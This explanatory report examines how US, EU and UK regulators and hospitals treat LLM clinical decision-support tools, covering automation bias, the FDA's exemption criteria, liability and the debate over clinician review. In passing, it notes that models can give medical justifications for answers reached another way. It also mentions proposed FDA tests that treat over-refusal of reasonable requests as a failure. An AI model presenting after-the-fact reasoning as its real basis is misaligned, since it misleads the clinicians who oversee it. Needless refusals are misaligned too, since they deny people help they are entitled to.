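A real tool would probably do worse than this one. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score and keep nearly all the right ones. A tool that relies on its own confidence estimates would show some wrong scores and hide more of the right ones.

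Missing a needed treatment for respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unneeded one, so patients can fare worse even when accuracy partly recovers. In the chest-pain case, a tool might show "strained muscle: likely" and defer to the doctor on pulmonary embolism. If she responded as these clinicians did, she would be less likely to look for a clot than if she had no tool.

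## What regulators and safety bodies require

Regulators decide whether a clinical decision support tool must be tested before it goes on sale. In the United States, that depends largely on whether a clinician can review the basis of the tool's recommendations.

### Official warnings

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, publishes an annual list of health technology hazards. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks the misuse of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first for 2026, and notes that regulators do not treat these chatbots as medical devices. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* describes a chatbot that wrongly approved the placement of an electrode used in surgery, which could have burned the patient. ECRI's *AI Resources* reports that the "AI diagnostic dilemma" is first on the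 organisation's separate list of patient-safety concerns, though neither list measures how many injuries occurred.

The World Health Organization gave a similar warning in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images and sound as well as text. It listed false and incomplete statements among the risks, along with automation bias in professionals and patients. Its advice to governments, developers and health services has no legal force.

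The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider generative AI devices in November 2024 and November 2025. The committee advises the agency but does not make rules.

### The American exemption

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

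The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the first version with its 2022 predecessor. The passages it quotes appear almost word for word in the 29 January version, so the comparison still applies.

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
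2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A developer can sell exempt software without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. Small differences in the data that software analyses can determine whether it is exempt. For example, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

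The fourth criterion is the hardest for an LLM to meet. The FDA's reissued guidance (2026) recommends that developers state who the tool is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data and clinical study results. With each recommendation, the tool should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. Developers may use other methods if these also allow independent review.

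In two of the FDA's examples, a tool is a device because the doctor can't fully check the basis for its recommendations. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used or which variables most influenced its recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression, but the doctor can't read the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or see which of them best match her patient.

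The criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, not what clinicians do. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it does not generally expect them to show that clinicians review the recommendations or catch the wrong ones.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a tool was a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA has deleted both statements. It still says that a specific diagnostic output fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note that this policy, known as enforcement discretion, leaves the FDA free to change its mind.

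One of the FDA's examples of software it would not regulate predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency does not say how far ahead software must predict to avoid regulation.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore can't meet the fourth criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger think this changes nothing in practice, because such software already failed the third.

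Urgency counts under both the third and fourth criteria. This may matter more now that the FDA exercises enforcement discretion for some software that fails only the third. If urgency counted only under the third, the developer of an emergency tool that gave a single answer because only one was appropriate could argue that the tool met all the other criteria and qualified for that discretion.

The FDA now accepts a less detailed description of how the software works and asks developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. Clinicians are more likely to read a short description, but it may give them less to check.

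FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the updates as incremental.

### One diagnosis with citations

Suppose a GP sees a man whose heel hurts most with his first steps each morning. An LLM reads his notes, suggests plantar fasciitis (a common cause of heel pain) and links to two guidelines. The table compares this tool with the one used for the woman with chest pain, assuming each developer intended its tool for the use described.

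| Criterion | Heel pain in a GP clinic | Chest pain in an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met if the tool reads only text and single results | Met on the same condition, but not if it analyses the heart tracing |
| 2. Medical information | Met for notes and guidelines | Met for notes and guidelines |
| 3. Recommendation, not a directive | Probably not met by a single diagnosis, but the FDA would not enforce the rules if the alternatives were highly improbable | Not met, and a clot in the lung is a realistic alternative |
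| 4. Independent review | Depends on what the tool shows besides the links | Not met, because the decision is urgent |

The chest-pain tool is therefore very likely a device. The FDA gives the similar example of software that uses findings from ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.

The FDA lists summaries of patient data among the functions that meet the third criterion, so the part of the tool that wrote the six-line summary and left out the knee replacement could be exempt, even though the part that suggested a strained muscle is not. When a product combines exempt and device functions, the FDA focuses its review on the device function.

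The FDA would allow a tool to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the tool can misjudge whether they are. If it wrongly rules out a blood clot and gives a strained muscle as the only diagnosis, its output will look the same as if a clot really were highly improbable.

For the man with heel pain, the links alone may not satisfy the fourth criterion, because the FDA also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to this patient. The FDA mentions matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline as one way to show this. An LLM can write out such a match, and the GP can check it against the notes and the guideline.

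However, that match may not have produced the suggestion, since models can give medical reasons for answers they reached in another way. The tool could pass if the FDA only wants an argument that the GP can check, but most LLMs would probably fail if it wants the variables that actually influenced the recommendation, as the mammogram example suggests. None of the FDA's worked examples mentions a language model, so developers have to guess which reading applies.

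The FDA would not extend enforcement discretion to a tool that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. An LLM that answers from its training text and adds a citation afterwards may well have this problem.

The largest gap in regulatory requirements concerns intended use. A developer can describe its tool as unsuitable for emergencies, but a doctor can still use it while treating a patient with chest pain.

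### The FDA's plans for generative devices

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no rules. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes it in detail. The agency would rate each function by how strongly it directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would be high-risk even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

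Under the proposed tests, developers would repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers change. False confidence and refusing too many reasonable requests would both count as safety failures. The tests of communication would include automation bias. Before allowing a device to influence care, a developer could run it on real patients and hide its output from the clinicians, as the Madrid study did with simulated patients.

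Testing the model alone cannot show what happens when a doctor uses it. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as saying that the right comparison may involve "the combined performance of the clinician and device". A trial of the two together could detect a tool that is accurate on its own but leads doctors to accept its errors.

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that studies before launch cover only one version of a model and can bankrupt a company. Innolitics would benefit from cheaper approval, but its point about versions is sound, since a hospital may soon be using a version that the study didn't cover.

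Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the paper does not settle which generative functions are devices in the first place. Formal rules could take months or years. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance". By early November, the agency had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

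Sources disagree about whether any generative AI device has clearance. MedTech Dive reports no medical device on the market that uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics says the FDA cleared an LLM-enabled product from UpDoc in December 2025. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, because Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

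### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption. Its medical device law generally puts software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment decisions in the second-lowest of four risk classes or higher, so an independent body must assess it. An LLM sold to suggest diagnoses would need that assessment even if it gave its reasons and sources.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes AI medical devices that need a third-party conformity assessment. Developers must design the system so that users can interpret its output, supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and make human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, override or ignore its output, and stop it.

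The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since even physicians trained in the weaknesses of LLMs followed errors deliberately planted in LLM output.

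The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. In a separate revision of device law, the European Commission has also proposed to stop applying the high-risk duties directly to medical devices.

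In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under older device rules. Some of this software falls into the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance on software that takes notes during consultations, a product that also uses generative AI to summarise will probably count as a medical device. The guidance tells NHS organisations to use products with at least the lowest class of registration and to carry out their own clinical safety assessment. It does little about GPs and hospital doctors who put clinical questions to ChatGPT through personal accounts. In 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

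### Guidance for hospitals

When a tool is exempt, American hospitals have to do much of the checking themselves. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) notes that no national policy guides the adoption of AI that is not a device. Other federal agencies have some authority over it, but the task force considers that authority too limited.

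The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to:

- assign responsibility for AI and set policies for its use
- protect patients' data and tell patients about AI where appropriate
- assess risks and biases before using a tool
- monitor the tool's performance afterwards
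- report safety events confidentially
- train staff

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. Monitoring is the most demanding of the tasks it recommends. A large hospital may be able to have physicians compare summaries with full records every month, but a small clinic probably can't.

Confidential reporting could help small clinics most, because an error that one clinic sees once may be common across a hundred clinics. Such reports would still miss errors that nobody connects with the software.

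### Who carries the liability

If the woman with chest pain sued her doctor, an American court would usually ask whether a reasonably careful emergency doctor would have done the same. The tool's legal status would not settle this. The doctor could argue that the summary hid the knee replacement, but the patient's lawyer could reply that the letter was in the record and that a pulse of 108 was reason to look again. The lawyer's case might be stronger if the tool was sold on the basis that clinicians can review its output.

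The doctor may also face a claim if she rejects correct advice. If the tool had suggested a clot and she had dismissed it, a log of the suggestion would be strong evidence against her. Fear of liability could therefore make doctors more or less willing to follow a tool, depending on which mistake they think a court would punish.

A federal anti-discrimination rule also places duties on users. It bans discrimination by clinical algorithms in organisations that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals and medical practices. The AMA had opposed what it called a "sweeping liability proposal" in the rule before the government finalised it.

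The EU is making it easier for injured patients to claim compensation from developers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Patients will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. A hallucination would not automatically count as a defect, particularly if the developer had warned about it.

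### The dispute over independent review

Critics argue that independent review makes clinicians responsible for errors they are unlikely to catch. Their strongest evidence is the study in which junior clinicians missed most of the hallucinations. The FDA accepts part of this argument, since it does not count software for urgent decisions as reviewable. But its test depends on how urgent the decision is, not how busy the clinician is. A GP who sees 30 patients a day and spends two minutes per patient checking suggestions needs an extra hour, even if none of the decisions is urgent. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training".

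Clinicians may also lack the means to check an AI tool's output. The AMA wants decision-support tools to provide information that physicians can "understand, evaluate, and trust". Source links don't fully meet this standard, because they can't show what a summary of a patient's record has left out.

Defenders reply that a professional should make the final decision because she can examine the patient, ask further questions and consider what the patient wants. They also argue that Congress deliberately left reviewable software outside the FDA's control. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) summarises complaints that the 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back innovative tools. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* lists Senator Bill Cassidy among the critics.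 The complaint about the statute has some merit, because the Act's test is whether software is intended to enable review, not whether each clinician carries it out.

Delaying approval also harms patients when a tool prevents more errors than it causes. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in their notes, which gives some support to this view, although the later trial found no clear benefit in patient outcomes. But without testing, nobody knows which tools prevent more errors than they cause. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they still warn that unvalidated risk scores and diagnostic suggestions could harm patients.

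Developers could test what both sides assume about clinicians' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A developer could give its intended users a mix of both at their normal pace of work and report how many of each they accept. This would cost far less than a trial of patient outcomes and would fit the usability testing that the FDA already mentions. If clinicians rejected most of the wrong recommendations and few of the right ones, the case for exempting that tool would be much stronger.

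The FDA's proposal to rely more on monitoring covers only devices, so it does not resolve the dispute. A tool that qualifies for the exemption avoids both review before sale and any monitoring the FDA might require afterwards.
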